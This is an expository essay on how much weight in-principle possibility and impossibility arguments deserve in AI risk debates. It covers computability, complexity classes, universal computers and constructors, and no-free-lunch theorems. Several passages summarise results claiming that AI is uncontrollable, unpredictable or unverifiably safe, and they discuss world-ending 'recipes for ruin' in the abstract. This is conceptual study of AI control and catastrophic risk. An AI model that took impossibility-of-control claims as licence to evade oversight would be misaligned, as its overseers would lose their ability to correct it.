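# How Much Weight In-Principle Possibility and Impossibility Arguments Deserve in AI Risk Debates

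## What an in-principle argument claims

An in-principle argument reasons from logic, mathematics or physical law, rather than from anything people have built or observed, to a claim that something can or cannot happen. Such arguments are common where direct evidence is thin. Much of the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that nobody has yet built, so both sides often argue about what is possible at all. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives two reasons why better evidence is hard to get. A detailed, convincing route to human extinction would itself be dangerous to publish, and any route that people can describe in detail is, by definition, one that needs no superhuman intelligence.

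### Four uses

Some people use in-principle arguments to claim that powerful AI is impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human-level AI is "mathematically impossible" because computers execute algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its surroundings. They explicitly say that faster hardware would not help. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that if consciousness has causal power of its own, then some human abilities are "in principle inaccessible" to a system that only manipulates symbols.

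Others argue that safe AI is impossible because no one can ever prove an AI safe. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, holds that trying to make AI do what people want rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction". Yao argues that engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot write down every safety rule, yet training a safe system takes examples that only the full list of rules could supply. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) belongs to an older line of work in computability theory. One of the earlier results it lists turns the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) into the question of whether a program can do harm.

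Another argument is that machines can think, and powerful AI must therefore be possible, because the brain is a physical thing that thinks. Landgrebe and Smith set out a careful version in order to reject it. In this version, the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws, and a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system, according to a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch. They reply partly that this principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that a simulation needs a starting state, and that nobody can measure the state of the roughly $10^{26}$ particles in a brain.

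The last use concerns particular catastrophes. An example is the argument that we should expect a cheap device that destroys the world because no law of nature forbids one. Nielsen does not draw that conclusion, but he supplies the best-known kind of premise for it, which he calls a recipe for ruin. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a world-ending device. One of his examples is Ice-9, a fictional form of ice from a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. Some people answer that if Ice-9 were possible, it would already have formed in the oceans. Nielsen finds this only somewhat reassuring, because even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules might almost never arise by chance, and a designer does not depend on chance.

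### Levels of possibility

The word "possible" means different things in these arguments. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a list of reasons someone might give for not worrying about superintelligence, includes near its top the position that AI surpassing people is "fundamentally impossible (or at least practically impossible)". Practical impossibility is a much weaker claim than fundamental impossibility. It helps to distinguish six levels of possibility.

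1. Logically consistent: the description contains no contradiction. A largest prime number fails here. A spaceship that outruns light passes.
2. Allowed by physics: no known law rules it out. The spaceship fails.
3. Computable or constructible: some procedure yields the answer, or some series of operations on matter yields the object. A molecule might be perfectly stable once finished and still fall apart at every half-built stage.
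4. Affordable: the procedure fits within the time, memory, energy and money that someone could actually have.
5. Reachable from present tools: there is a route to it from what people own and know today. A pocket calculator costs very little to make, but no sum of money could have bought one in the year 1400.
6. Likely: somebody will take the route, or the thing will happen unaided, within the period that matters.

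Nielsen's own list of limits on a superintelligence happens to run through the first four. It will not prove that 2+2=5. It will not break the laws of physics. Probably, he thinks, it will not solve the halting problem, nor find a fast method for a large family of hard search problems. On recipes for ruin he keeps the later steps apart as well. People might be safe because no recipe exists, because no AI can find one, because safeguards stop people from learning it, or because nobody is both willing and able to use it. (He has strong doubts about all four.)

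Abundant computing power does not by itself make a result attainable. Nielsen points out that nobody could deduce from a perfect theory of physics and infinite computing power alone that human bodies use DNA. That fact depends on how evolution happened to go, so learning it requires observation.

A sound proof that something is self-contradictory rules it out at every higher level of this ladder, whereas a sound proof that it is consistent leaves five more levels at which it could be impossible. Impossibility at a higher level is also a weaker finding, because something nobody can afford today may be physically possible, and its price could fall.

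A bicycle lock shows how easy it is to confuse the levels. A thief who doesn't know the code to a four-dial lock can still open it by trying all 10,000 codes, which takes at most about five and a half hours at two seconds each. The same argument applies to a twelve-dial lock, but trying every code would take about 63,000 years. Anyone who concludes that the twelve-dial lock is useless has mistaken an argument about what is computable for one about what is feasible. Even with four dials, whether a thief will stand at a bicycle rack all afternoon is a further question, about likelihood. People make the reverse mistake when they say "No lock stops every thief, so there is no point in locking up", because they are predicting what will happen to one bicycle from the lack of a perfect guarantee.

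### How to read a theorem

A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion follows". The proof establishes the conclusion only where the assumptions hold, so a reader who wants to apply a theorem to a real machine should first check whether the machine satisfies the assumptions.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected several dozen results that bear on AI and noted which have proofs. Some of the proved results are conditional. One theorem about control holds "under perfect information and infinite speed", and a proof that AI is uncontrollable holds "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy also discuss a theorem that nobody can predict a superhuman AI. They point out that it rules out predictions that are both precise and consistent but leaves room for imperfect ones that are good enough, and they ask how much predictability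 is enough. They conclude that the results in their survey that come from the limits of logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees.

The other thing to look for is the small words that logicians call quantifiers: "for every", "for some", "for this one". Locks and keys will do again. "This key opens this lock" is a claim about one case. "This key opens some lock" is weaker, because it leaves open which. And two sentences with nearly the same words can be far apart:

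- For every lock there is a key that opens it.
- There is a key that opens every lock.

An ordinary hardware shop makes the first sentence true. The second requires a master key.

Many impossibility results rule out only a fully general method. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single program answers it correctly for every input. For any one input, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, but no general method can tell which one is right for every input. An undecidability result about programs therefore does not imply that no method works for a particular program, or for most programs that people write.

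Possibility results need the same care. The universal approximation theorem concerns neural networks, which are programs made of many simple adjustable units. Roughly, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, there is a network that approximates the function within that margin. Landgrebe and Smith stress how limited this existence claim is. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a finite amount of data will find the network, and it applies to a fixed function on a limited range.

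### Machines and costs

A mathematician needs an exact definition of a program to prove that no program can do something. Alan Turing gave the standard one in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and it fixes which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The Church–Turing thesis holds that some Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. Because the tape never runs out, "computable" includes calculations that would need more memory than the universe could hold, which is one place where the six levels do not form a strict order.

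Whether a problem is computable does not depend on how much time or memory it takes to solve. Complexity theory measures these resources, usually by how the number of steps grows with the input size, $n$. The most important comparison is between growth like $n^2$ and growth like $2^n$. The times below assume a billion steps per second.

| $n$ | $n^2$ steps | $2^n$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
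| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |

At $n = 100$ the $n^2$ method still finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Better hardware barely helps the exponential method, because a computer a thousand times faster raises the largest $n$ it can handle in the same time by about ten.

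Inputs of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. The worst case is the hardest input of a given size. The average case is the typical difficulty over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, so it depends on which distribution is chosen (the no-free-lunch theorems, for instance, weight all possible problems equally). The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a formula, a long list of conditions each of the form "this or that or the other". Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that one can often beat exhaustive search on a particular formula, and that the difficult question is whether one can *always* beat it. A method from 1985 always does, with a number of steps that grows roughly as $1.618^n$. At $n = 100$, that cuts the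 running time from 40 trillion years to about 25,000.

Theorists call a method fast if its worst-case number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check fast, whether or not anyone can find the proof fast. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the gap between checking and finding with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer. But the number of possible groups among three billion users has more than 2,000 digits, and nobody knows a significantly faster way to find the right one than going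 through them. Even so, if the group size is fixed at 300, going through every group of $n$ users takes on the order of $n^{300}$ steps, which is a polynomial. The problem is hard in the formal sense only when the group size is part of the input. A polynomial bound is therefore a useful but sometimes poor guide to whether a method is practical.

A reduction translates one problem into another. Suppose the task is to find 300 users of whom no two are friends. If we swap "friend" and "not friend" throughout the data, any method for finding groups of mutual friends solves this task too. To show that problem B is hard, one finds a fast translation from a known hard problem A into B, so that a fast method for B would give a fast method for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has such a translation into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT and the friends problem are both NP-complete,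 along with tens of thousands of others, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a whole family of inputs and does not make any single input hard.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a machine can test one candidate solution, erase it and reuse the space for the next. Games provide natural examples, such as whether White can force a win in chess within a set number of moves. That question has the form "is there a move such that for every reply there is a move such that...". The hardest problems in PSPACE typically alternate "for some" and "for every" in this way, while 3-SAT has only a single "for some".

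These labels describe how much computation a problem requires, and an author can use them alongside other kinds of claims. Yao's abstract opens with a logical contradiction and also reports that verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proof that an AI is unsafe can be checked quickly, but there may be no quick way to check that it is safe. The contradiction would belong on the lowest of the six levels, and the coNP result belongs on the level that concerns required computation.

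Most hardness claims also depend on an assumption. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so "NP-hard" means "has no fast general method, if P ≠ NP". Many theorists had relied since 1999 on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until it was refuted in October 2026. Fortnow states it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as the claim that there is a $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time $2^{cn}$. Refuting it requires showing that for every $c > 0$ some algorithm is faster. OpenAI did so, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a single algorithm whose exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of $n$. A simplified proof that Cook quotes supplies a separate algorithm for each $c$, which is enough. Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, the friends problem takes exponential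 time" are still true, but they no longer give a reason to believe their conclusions.

OpenAI's algorithm saves no computation in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out the input size at which the algorithm starts to do anything other than exhaustive search. Even the better of its two versions needs at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so it uses exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

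In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that a proof of a related algebraic conjecture the following month raised it to 96%. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he warns on Computational Complexity that the formal answer may not match the practical one. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P might differ from NP while existing software still solves the cases people care about.

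## Universal computers and universal constructors

A universal machine can do whatever any machine of its kind can do, given the right instructions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a universal calculating machine exists, and people often start from his proof when arguing that a computer could think. In the late 1940s John von Neumann extended the idea to machines that build things. His result supports the claim that a machine could copy itself, and people sometimes stretch it to claim that an advanced AI could make almost anything.

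### Turing's machine and the brain

The rule table of a Turing machine M is finite, so anyone can write it out as a string of symbols. Turing's idea was to put that string on the tape of another machine, the universal machine, along with the contents of M's tape and a note of M's current state and head position. For each step of M, the universal machine finds the symbol under M's head, looks up the rule for that symbol and M's current state, writes the new symbol, shifts the marker for M's head, and records M's new state. It calculates whatever M would calculate, only more slowly. A phone that can run both a chess program and a tax program relies on the same principle.

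Turing proved this by describing such a machine. McMullin, whose thesis compares Turing's and von Neumann's machines, points out that "universal" has since taken on a second meaning, "able to carry out every mechanical procedure". Turing's theorem shows only that one machine can simulate every Turing machine, and the stronger claim depends on the unproved Church–Turing thesis. The evidence for that thesis is good, though. Turing showed that his machines compute the same functions as a different formal system devised by Alonzo Church, and mathematicians have since shown the same for a number of others.

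The thesis concerns procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper. Digesting lunch is not one of those, and perhaps thinking isn't either. An argument for human-level AI therefore needs something stronger, a claim about physical systems:

1. The human brain produces human-level intelligence, and nothing non-physical does any of the work.
2. A computer with enough time and memory could calculate what a brain does, closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
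3. A machine that behaves as intelligently as a person counts as human-level AI.

If all three premises hold, then some program is a human-level AI. People who believe in an immaterial soul can deny the first premise. The physicist Roger Penrose denies the second because he thinks brains exploit physical effects that no computer can calculate. Nobody has found such an effect. A milder worry about the second premise is that brains work with continuous quantities, which a digital computer can only approximate. *Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers this well by pointing out that brains are noisy. A brain that could not correct for most of its noise could not hold a long train of thought, so digits far below the noise level cannot matter much. This does not answer Penrose, because the effects he proposes need not be small. Landgrebe and Smith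 object that nobody can measure the state of every particle in a brain. That is a reason to doubt that we could copy a particular person, but the second premise requires only that a suitable program exist.

The philosopher John Searle objected to the third premise by pointing out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. His objection matters a great deal to whether a machine understands or feels anything, but it matters less to risk, because a real burglar could use a simulated burglar's plan for getting into a house.

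The brain shows that human-level intelligence is feasible with modest resources, at least in living tissue, because it weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Turing's theorem is weaker evidence in this respect because it sets no limit on the time or memory a calculation may need. Whether human-level intelligence is also feasible with modest resources in silicon depends on how much of the brain's detail a program has to reproduce, which the three premises do not establish. The premises also do not show that machines could exceed human intelligence. That claim needs separate reasons, for example that transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, or that a program can run in thousands of copies.

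### Representing, finding and running

"Some program exists" is a weak statement. It leaves open whether anyone could find the program and whether anyone could afford to run it.

There are $100^{1000} = 10^{2000}$ possible conversations of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 100 symbols. A table could in principle list every possible beginning of such a conversation and, beside each, a reply that a clever and well-informed person might have written. (The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981.) The table is finite, so it exists as a mathematical object, and a very simple program using it would pass as a person for 1,000 characters. But the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. At one atom per entry, texts of 40 characters would use them all, since $100^{40} = 10^{80}$.

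The table is easy to define but impossible to store. The opposite case, a program that is easy to store but impossible to find in time, is just as common. For example, there exists a one-line program that prints next week's winning lottery numbers, and any phone could run it. Neither example gives any reason to expect a talking machine or a reliable way to win the lottery. The evidence that a small machine can hold a conversation is that brains and language models do it, with billions of neurons or up to trillions of stored numbers rather than $10^{2000}$ entries. People learned from brains and from building the models that sensible replies have enough structure for something compact to generate them, which they could not have learned from the table.

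The universal approximation theorem has the same limitation. A standard way to show that some network can approximate any continuous function is to build a bar chart of the function. With one input, the construction divides the range into narrow intervals, say ten. A few of the network's units can produce a bump over one interval and nothing elsewhere, so ten bumps of the right heights trace out the function. With two inputs, the same resolution takes 100 bumps, and with $d$ inputs it takes $10^d$. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so this construction would need $10^{784}$ bumps.

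Yet networks with fewer than a million adjustable numbers read handwritten digits of that size with over 99% accuracy. They succeed because pictures of digits occupy a tiny, orderly part of the space of all pictures, and training can exploit that order. The theorem explains very little of this success. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, but nobody took his proof as evidence that polynomials would soon be able to hold a conversation. Whether training can find a human-like function from a practical amount of data is a separate dispute about learnability.

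AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that does as well as possible in an unknown world. It considers every program $q$ that could be generating its experience, meaning every program that reproduces all its observations so far when fed its past actions. It then picks the policy $\pi$ (a complete plan for how to act in every situation) with the highest weighted reward:

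$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \, V_q(\pi)$$

Here $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, so simpler explanations get more weight, and $V_q(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy would earn if $q$ were the true world. No computer can run AIXI, because finding every program that fits the observations would require solving the halting problem. Hutter also gave a version that considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps per decision. It is computable, but each decision takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For programs of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), that is more than $10^{301}$ steps.

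AIXI makes it plausible that "better than people at nearly everything" is a consistent idea, but it is not evidence that anyone could build such a machine. Its uncomputability doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible either, since a machine could fall far short of AIXI and still outperform every human.

### A claimed proof that a safe superintelligence exists

Some people have used the lookup-table idea to argue that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what people want, must be possible. They treat an AI as a fixed table from everything it might observe to everything it might do. There are finitely many such tables, so they can be ranked by how well the future turns out under each. A table could issue the same orders as any group of people and achieve the same results. The best table therefore does at least as well as the best possible human government, and they call that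 table an aligned superintelligence. The proof is nonconstructive, meaning it shows that such a table exists without giving a way to find it.

The label is the proof's weak point. Someone who thinks superintelligence is incompatible with a good future would expect the best futures to contain none, in which case the best table might do very little. Proving this person wrong requires an example of a machine that is both far more capable than people and good for them. Defenders of the proof answer that a machine better than people at every task would also be better at holding back. This informal reply doesn't depend on the table and seems to me more persuasive.

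Another objection is that a real computer, unlike a table, takes time to answer, gives off heat and takes up room, all of which affect the future being ranked in the proof. Some tables may not match any possible machine. If a region of space has $N$ possible physical states, there are $2^N$ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to those states. Since $2^N$ is always larger than $N$, most of these assignments correspond to no arrangement of matter in the region.

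*Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It assumes that every person could have an AI copy so accurate that no detector using up to $10^{35}$ computing operations could tell their outputs apart. It then considers replacing the people who run the world with their copies, one at a time, starting at the top. If any replacement changed how things turned out, the rest of the world would have served as a detector, which contradicts the assumption. A world run by the copies therefore has the same prospects as a world run by people.

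Small differences can add up over the steps of this induction. If each replacement could undetectably shift the odds of a disaster by one in a billion, there would be no guarantee left after eight billion replacements. The post also concerns an unusual sort of superintelligence, an organisation of human-like AIs, and it advises against building a "strongly superhuman black box", the sort that most worries people.

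Still, these arguments make it hard to maintain that "aligned superintelligence" is a contradiction in terms. They don't affect Yao's argument, because Yao alleges a contradiction in trying to train a safe system from examples, and a safe system could exist even if that method never produced one.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that computers could in principle think, but he also argues from universality that no AI could understand something that people in principle could not. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this with computing, where a modest set of abilities makes a machine universal and there is no higher level to reach. In his view, an AI might think faster or remember more than people do, but people can extend their own speed and memory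 with computers.

This claim is much less secure than Turing's theorem. Nobody has defined "explanation" as exactly as Turing defined a machine, so there is no precise statement to prove yet. There are also no independent definitions that have turned out to agree.

Even if Deutsch is right and the only differences are in speed and memory, those differences can be enormous. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but at one step per second they would need 32 years for the billion steps a laptop completes in about a second, and they might still not understand the result. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, one day of its work would take the person about 2,700 years. Nobody treats a home computer from 1980 and a modern data centre as equals, though both are universal given enough memory.

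*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a different argument, that AI will stay weak because the computation it needs rises steeply, but its reply is useful here too. It faults that argument for ignoring constant factors, additional resources and the disproportionate returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A contest over money or territory has a deadline, so a side can still lose even if it would eventually have understood everything. Deutsch's claim therefore gives little reason to think people could keep up with an AI, even though it is a reason to doubt that an AI would be incomprehensible.

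### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Turing's machines only rearrange symbols. As McMullin notes, no Turing machine can build another Turing machine, or anything else. Von Neumann wanted to study machines that operate on the same sort of material they are made of. He began by asking how living things could have grown more complex over time when machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. According to McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, von Neumann mainly wanted to explain this growth in complexity, and self-copying was one part of the solution.

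Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out his design. It has three working parts and a description:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine in a given class when fed a description of it.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description.
- A controller, C, switches A and B on in turn.
- A description of A, B and C together, written $f(A+B+C)$, comes attached to the machine.

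To reproduce the machine, the controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the description symbol by symbol without interpreting it. The controller then starts the constructor, which reads the description as instructions and builds a new A, B and C. Finally, the controller attaches the duplicate description to the new machine. The result is $(A+B+C) + f(A+B+C)$, an exact copy of the original.

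The design works because the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy without interpreting. If the constructor had to build the new description from instructions too, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

The design also solves the puzzle about complexity. If the description includes any further machine D, the parent builds a copy of itself with D attached. A chance change to the description of D passes to all later generations, so descendants can become more complicated than their ancestors. Von Neumann lectured on this in 1949, four years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Cells turned out to work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins from the genetic instructions, and enzymes copy the DNA without interpreting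 it.

Von Neumann needed an exactly defined world for his proof, so he chose a cellular automaton. This is an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, all the cells update together, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. A machine in this world is a pattern of cells. It reads a description from a long row of cells and extends an arm across the grid to set blank cells, one at a time, to the states the description specifies.

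Von Neumann died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966. Freitas and Merkle put the size of the self-copying machine at many millions of cells, but later designs are far smaller. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which he and Renato Nobili produced in 1994 using an extended set of rules with 32 states. Its body has 6,329 cells and its description has another 145,315. It takes about 63 billion ticks to make one copy, or two years at 1,000 ticks per second. When the design appeared in print, its inventors had never seen it finish. A 2008 design works under the original 29-state rules, with 18,589 cells in its body and 294,844 in its description.

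### What "universal" leaves out

A universal constructor is universal only relative to a chosen set of parts. A robot that could assemble every possible Lego model still could not make a wristwatch. McMullin warns against assuming, by analogy with computers, that the word means more than this. If the Church–Turing thesis is right, a universal Turing machine can do every calculation that any other system can do, which gives computing a common standard of universality that construction lacks. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, McMullin adds that it is not even trivial to ensure that a "universal" constructor belongs to the set of machines it can construct. Von Neumann avoided this problem by considering only machines that start out inactive.

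To make anything that is physically possible, a machine would need both a good design and suitable laws of physics. Adams, Berner and colleagues (2017), in *Physical Universality, State-Dependent Dynamics and Open-Ended Evolution*, point out that the laws would have to allow some process to bring about any transformation consistent with them and with the available resources. Some simple cellular automata have been proven to have this property, but those proofs do not establish that the actual universe has it.

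Self-copying requires much less than universality, and even crystals copy themselves in a crude way. To exclude such trivial cases, Burks proposed counting only self-copying machines that are also general-purpose computers. McMullin recounts that Gabor Herman showed the weakness of this test in 1973 with a grid whose cells spread like a crystal, although each contains the working head of a universal Turing machine. Von Neumann's own test was whether a machine could pass on mutations.

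The proof also leaves out most of what makes manufacturing hard. In von Neumann's informal version, the machine sits in a stockroom of finished parts, and in the grid, a blank cell becomes any part it needs to be. Nobody has to mine, refine or transport anything. Freitas and Merkle observe that in the grid even construction is a kind of information processing. The grid has no fuel or friction, its cells never wear out, and its clock reaches every cell at the same instant. The constructor cannot inspect its building site and has to assume it is empty, and a stray signal can wreck the whole machine.

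Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, tries to restore some of the physics. Constructor theory states the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. Marletto assumes that only simple raw materials such as water and small organic molecules are plentiful, that every machine wears out, and that errors happen. She argues that accurate self-reproduction is still possible under these conditions, but only with von Neumann's division between a recipe and the machinery that copies and executes it. The system maintains itself by building a new machine from the recipe before the old one fails. The recipe must also be digital, because errors can be corrected only if there are gaps between allowed values, and in a continuous range a slightly wrong value is also allowed.

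This result is stronger than von Neumann's, but it still concerns only a weak sense of possibility. Marletto calls a task possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. She assumes enough time and energy, and does not address how likely self-reproducers are to arise. Whether engineers could build a particular replicator, such as a molecular assembler that makes things atom by atom, also depends on the parts, energy budget, error rate and copying time, which her result does not specify.

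### Wigner's argument that life is improbable

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner used quantum mechanics to argue nearly the opposite, that the probability of a self-reproducing system is zero. He divided the world into an organism, its food and the waste. In quantum mechanics, the combined state of all three changes by a fixed mathematical rule. Wigner asked what share of all conceivable rules would turn one organism plus food into two organisms plus waste. Living states make up a minute fraction of the possible states of that much matter, and as that fraction shrinks, the share of suitable rules goes to zero. If the actual rule resembles one drawn at random, self-reproduction essentially never happens.

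Wigner admitted that his derivation was not rigorous. He knew that bacteria exist and concluded that quantum mechanics needed additional "biotonic" laws to account for life, so the existence of bacteria does not by itself answer his argument.

Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, replied that Wigner had overlooked how DNA copies itself. Suppose a molecule A has a minute chance $\varepsilon$ of directly producing another A. If A instead produces an arbitrary molecule B, which then produces A, each step has a chance of about $\varepsilon$, so the chance of both is about $\varepsilon^2$. But the two strands of DNA fit each other, so each serves as a template for the other. Both steps then have a probability close to 1, and so does their product. Photographers use the same process when they make a negative and then print from it. Fong adds that only the genetic molecule has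 to copy itself, that its building blocks are already present in the surroundings, and that the copy need not be perfect.

Marletto finds a more general fault in Wigner's reasoning, which applies to any specialised construction and so would also rule out a car factory. Philosophers call this proving too much. An argument that, if sound, would rule out something known to exist must contain a mistake. The factory is a better counterexample than the bacterium because nobody thinks cars need special laws of physics. Factories work because a recipe breaks the job into small steps, each of which ordinary physics allows. A law of nature can be extremely unusual among conceivable laws without having the design of an organism or a car built into it. The forces that let one strand of DNA attract its partner are unusual in this way, but that doesn't affect what they do in a cell.

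## Averages over all possible problems

Wigner treated the actual laws of physics as a random draw from all conceivable ones. Several well-known arguments about AI treat problems, goals or minds the same way. They give every possibility equal weight and assume that whatever holds for most of them will hold for the real case. Sceptics about powerful AI usually base this argument on the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and his colleagues proved in the 1990s. Some people who worry about AI reason similarly about the goals an AI might have.

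### The theorems and their smallest case

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, loosely, for any two methods of learning from examples, each does better than the other on unseen cases for equally many possible targets. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a counterpart for search, where the task is to find an input with a good score by trying inputs one at a time. All search methods, including picking inputs at random, do equally well on average over every possible scoring function.

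The smallest interesting case has three points, and a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each. There are $2^3 = 8$ such functions.

| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ | $g_5$ | $g_6$ | $g_7$ | $g_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Point 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Point 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a learner has seen a 0 at point 1 and a 1 at point 2. Only $g_3$ and $g_4$ fit, and they differ at point 3, so a guess of 0 is right for one of them and a guess of 1 is right for the other. Whichever two points the learner sees, and whatever values it finds there, exactly two functions remain and they differ at the unseen point. Every guess is therefore right for exactly half of the remaining functions, however it was reached. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026)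 gives the general count. With $n$ points, $k$ possible values and $m$ points seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them take any given value at any given unseen point, so a guess is right for one in $k$ of them.

The same table shows the search theorem. Suppose the task is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. The first look succeeds for four of the eight functions, whichever point is tried. If it finds a 0, four functions remain, and a second look at either remaining point succeeds for two of them. The third look succeeds for one of the last two functions, and the other has no 1. These numbers are the same for every search strategy, but they count only the points tried, and Wolpert and Macready explicitly leave out running time.

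Some consequences of the uniform average sound absurd. Scientists often test several learning methods on held-out data, then use the one that did best. Averaged over all possible problems, using the one that did worst works just as well.

### What the average assumes

Giving all eight functions equal weight is equivalent to filling in each column of the table by tossing a fair coin three times. Coin tosses are independent, so the values already seen carry no information about the rest, and all learners tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) conclude in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that using the uniform average in effect assumes that learning is impossible.

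Wolpert replied that anyone who reweights the problems to favour method A could equally have reweighted them to favour B, and that if we average over all possible weightings, the two methods tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the unexplained assumption up a level, because giving all the weightings equal weight also needs a justification. They also ask what it would mean for the universe to generate learning problems with fixed chances. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert wrote that nobody should read the theorems as an endorsement of a uniform distribution. He uses it as a tool for comparing methods, and he takes the main lesson to be that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to.

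The search theorem doesn't require every possible function to be equally likely. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for a finite set of equally likely functions, all search methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that whenever the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the inputs. If the functions are photographs, with a brightness for each pixel, the set must contain every scrambled version of each photograph. A search method for ordinary photographs can use the tendency of neighbouring pixels to match, but scrambling destroys that pattern.

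Igel and Toussaint also report that closed sets make up a negligible share of all sets of functions. For the eight functions above, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, or one in 17. With ten points instead of three, the share is about one in $10^{305}$. But these figures count every possible set equally, and real sets of problems are not drawn at random, just as real problems are not. The photographs give a better reason to think that the condition fails in practice.

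### The case against general intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Accounts of it usually begin with an AI whose general problem-solving ability slightly exceeds that of people. Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no method can beat chance across all possible problems. He held that intelligence makes sense only relative to a kind of problem, such as the problem of being an octopus or of being human.

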